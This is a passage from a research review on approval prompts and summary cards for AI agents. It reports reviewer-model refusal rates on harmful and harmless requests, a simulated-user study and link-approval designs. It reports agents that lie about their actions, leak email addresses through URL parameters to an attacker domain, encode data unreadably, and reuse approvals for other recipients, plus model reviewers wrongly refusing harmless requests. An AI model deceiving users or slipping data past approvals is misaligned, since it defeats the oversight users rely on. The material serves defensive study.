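The models judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. They refused 30 percent of the harmful requests when they saw the agent's description and 98 percent when they saw the card. All 15 models approved the blind copy when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

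They also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests when shown the card, but none when shown the descriptions. Much of this increase seems to result from how the test was built. The researchers used placeholders instead of message text, and 88 of the 103 wrong refusals cited one. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 percent. The card therefore helped the models a great deal and may cause few wrong refusals, though real messages and addresses could contain other details that look odd to a reviewer.

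Tests with simulated users show how the card could fail with people who trust the agent's explanation. In one test, the agent lied about what it was doing, and 54 percent of attacks succeeded when the user saw only the agent's description. With the card, a simulated user who compared it with the task let through 3 percent of attacks, but one who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen still let through 54 percent. Removing the explanation reduced that to 5 percent.

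The explanation made almost no difference to the language models, but nobody knows which of the simulated users real people resemble. A cautious link prompt would leave out the agent's reason for opening the link, or hide it until the user asks.

The study assumed that each prompt makes people more likely to approve the next one, but it didn't measure how quickly real people tire. In the study's central setting, 35 percent of attacks succeeded when the software asked about everything, and 31 percent succeeded when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks in the second case came from actions the software allowed without asking. These figures show how the risk of tiring people with prompts trades off against the risk of asking too little, under one set of assumptions.

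The design would need changes before it could protect links. Kodathala and colleagues' software stores a web address only up to the end of its path. A card based on that shortened address would leave out the parameters, where the `attacker.example` address carries the stolen data. The software also executes the stored version of an action, so it might not send the parameters. That would stop the leak but break a flight search that has its dates in parameters.

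Irshad and colleagues' card for browser agents shows whether a recipient or amount came from the user or from a web page, which helps the user decide whether the task needs the data. For a link, the card records only the domain, and no card appears when the agent just fetches a page. The card also relies on approximate matching, which can flag a legitimate recipient whom the user only implied. A similar check on a flight search might fail to connect "Heathrow" with `LHR`.

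### Asking less often with the same prompt

Yan's simulated day tested the number of prompts more than their content, because everyone saw the same plain descriptions. One group decided on every action, another wrote standing rules, and a third had a model that let some actions run and asked them about the rest.

| | Every action | Automatic review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
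| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Automatic review removed eight of the 18 prompts, all for actions the tasks required. Seven of the remaining ten were for unrequested actions and deserved a refusal, but people refused no more of them than the group that saw all 18 prompts. Like the result for the standing rules, this counts against the idea that prompts fail only because there are too many, although the session may have been too short to cause much fatigue. People with automatic review completed 97 percent of the required work, compared with 94 percent in the group that approved everything.

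The rules reduced protection. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in that group, people had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. "Never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions, but also 11 required ones. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, but the result was similar among the people assigned at random at the start.

The categories may have been too broad. A single rule about spending money covered both the airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass they hadn't. But every action that read private data was unrequested, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked anything the user had requested. People couldn't have known that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

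When people got a prompt about something they had earlier said the agent should never do, they still approved it in 24 of 56 cases. The group felt no less in control than the others, so a company that asked its users whether they felt in control would have missed the weaker protection.

Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data, and hasn't tested them.

### Four changes to link prompts

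These experiments suggest four changes for links. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on people deciding whether to open one.

| Change | Prompts for 24 flight searches on one site | Nearest evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a site for one task | 1 | 16 people choosing limited approvals for other tools |
| Show only the personal data being sent | Up to 24 | 80 people shown more details of other actions |
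| Set a standing rule for a booking site | None once the rule exists | 35 people using much broader rules, with worse protection |
| Refuse codes that nobody can read | None if the addresses are readable | None |

The design closest to approval for one task is ConLeash, which *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents for agents that use connectors. Its prompts let the user choose how much to approve, such as searching one file or searching the folder it is in. If the agent later goes beyond what the user approved, ConLeash prompts the user again.

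In a study with 16 people, participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3 percent of decisions when they could give a narrow one, compared with 13.3 percent when the only lasting choice covered a whole tool. Earlier approvals covered 41.9 percent of the agent's actions, which then ran without a prompt. The study did not measure whether people refused harmful requests more often, or how they behaved over months of use. Thirteen of the 16 said they normally click "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and a narrow approval at least limits the damage from that habit.

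For the flight comparison, a user could let `flights.example` receive airports and dates until the task is finished. That would cover all 24 searches, but a link that also contained the user's email address would trigger a new prompt. ConLeash doesn't yet support time limits such as "for today". It uses a language model to classify each action before fixed rules decide, which took 4.7 seconds per action. That adds nearly two minutes over 24 searches, though storing earlier results could avoid most of the delay.

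The prompt could show only the personal data in the address, and which site would receive it. For example, it could show that `flights.example` will receive "Heathrow, Lisbon and 12 March, from your message". For the attack, it would show that `attacker.example` will receive "your email address". People could read either in a few seconds, and a leak would stand out even if the agent had encoded the data, provided that the software decoded it.

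That condition matters because a list that omits the stolen item could be worse than no list if users stop looking at the address. Hossain and colleagues' software missed or was inconclusive about one violation in nine. They want to test whether people notice when a summary is wrong, and recommend stating when evidence is missing. A link prompt could do this by warning that part of an address is unreadable.

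A standing rule could let a named booking site receive cities, dates and the number of guests, but block names and contact details unless the user is completing a booking. Such a rule is much narrower than Yan's categories and, unlike "ask", decides most cases in advance.

People could write such rules themselves. Participants in a study by Li and colleagues wrote 48 in ordinary language, and the software enforced 45 of them correctly. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. Software could also suggest rules based on a user's past choices. A model by Wu, Yang and colleagues predicted people's data-sharing decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy. Being wrong about one time in seven seems tolerable for a suggestion that the user confirms, but not for sending data without asking.

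A lasting rule also repeats any mistake the user makes in accepting it. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulated attacks, the agent tried to reuse an approval for a different recipient. Letting users approve "similar" actions cut the attack's success rate from 20 percent to zero with a fairly attentive simulated user, but raised it from 30 to 70 percent with a careless one. Their software never lets the web address vary under such an approval, so a site that puts dates in the path would still need 24 approvals.

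If the model has written a code into an address that neither the user nor the software can read, asking the user achieves little. The software could refuse the address and tell the agent to write the values in plain text, which an ordinary flight search allows. The user also can't read codes that the agent copied from elsewhere, such as those in signed download links, but instead of refusing these links, the software can check whether the agent copied them unchanged.

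How much blocking uncertain actions reduces the completion of harmless tasks depends on how often the software can't assess an action. When Hossain and colleagues blocked every action that their software flagged or couldn't assess, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52, and its completion of harmless tasks fell only from 87 to 83 percent. When the software had information about only part of what the agent had done, blocking the actions it couldn't assess reduced completion to 77 percent.
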